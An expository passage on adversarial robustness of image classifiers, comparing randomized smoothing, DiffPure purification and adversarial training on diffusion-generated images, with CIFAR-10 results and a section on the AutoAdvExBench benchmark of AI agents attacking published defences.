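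Kassis and colleagues object that such guarantees cover only small ℓ2 changes and need thousands of samples per image. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.933, which by the formula gives R = 1.5σ. If 1,000 copies agree, R is about 2.5σ. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to about 1.7. Covering all of these changes with 1,000 samples would require a σ of about 0.7, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, which is roughly four times the noise that DiffPure adds. Few copies of a photograph would keep the right label under that much noise.

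The guarantee holds against any new attack algorithm, but only for changes within the distance R. The smooth attack on DiffPure would often exceed R, because its changes can be large in ℓ2 even though they are hard to see.

### Generating images for adversarial training

A diffusion model can also help during training. The defender uses it to generate many new images, gives them class labels, and runs adversarial training on the generated and real images together. The diffusion model is not used at test time. Rob-GAN had used a GAN in a similar way, also to make the classifier robust near more images.

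Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues tried several generative models as sources of extra training images in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021). Nie and colleagues report that diffusion models worked best. In their comparison, which used AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the 28-layer network trained with diffusion-generated images had 65.2% accuracy. The best 28-layer network trained without extra images had 61.7%, and the best trained with extra real images had 62.7%. The networks' training methods may differ in other ways, so the extra images may not account for the whole gain.

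Lee and Kim tested these networks and the purifiers with the same two attacks:

| Defence on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on generated images, 28 layers | 87.5% | 66.0% | 63.4% |
| Training on generated images, 70 layers | 88.8% | 69.0% | 66.1% |
| DiffPure, 28 layers | 90.1% | 46.8% | 63.6% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier, 28 layers | 90.2% | 55.8% | 70.5% |

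For the trained networks, AutoAttack was slightly stronger than PGD, as expected. For the purifiers it was 15 to 17 points weaker, so their AutoAttack figures are poor evidence of their robustness. A trained classifier is a single deterministic network, so an attacker can compute its exact gradient without differentiating through a long process or averaging over randomness. If the network resists a strong attack, masked gradients are therefore a much less likely explanation.

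Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure made an adversarially trained classifier more robust. Using better gradients, Lee and Kim found that it made the classifier less robust. Under PGD, the 70-layer network trained on generated images had 69.0% accuracy without a purifier, 58.2% with a diffusion purifier at t* = 0.1, and 53.0% at t* = 0.2.

The highest accuracy under AutoAttack among the CIFAR-10 networks in their comparison was 66.6%, from a network trained on extra real images. That figure dates from early 2023 and isn't the current record. Wang, Pang and colleagues reported a further gain that year in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*.

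Generated images don't add new kinds of perturbation to training, so there is no particular reason to expect them to improve protection against, say, a spatial attack.

### Can AI agents re-test defences?

Specialists took more than two years to establish how weak DiffPure was. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do this kind of work. An agent receives the paper and code for a defence against adversarial examples and has to produce images that defeat it. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from real research and 24 simplified ones from a course.

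The best agent on research code succeeded against 21% of the defences. Another agent succeeded against 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the research implementations. These results date from early 2025 and probably understate what newer agents can do. Old code was an obstacle for people too. Carlini and colleagues had 211 suitable papers with published code, but could get the defences from only 46 to run. They caution that a success on the benchmark isn't a definitive break of the defence, since they may have used a simplified version or poor settings.
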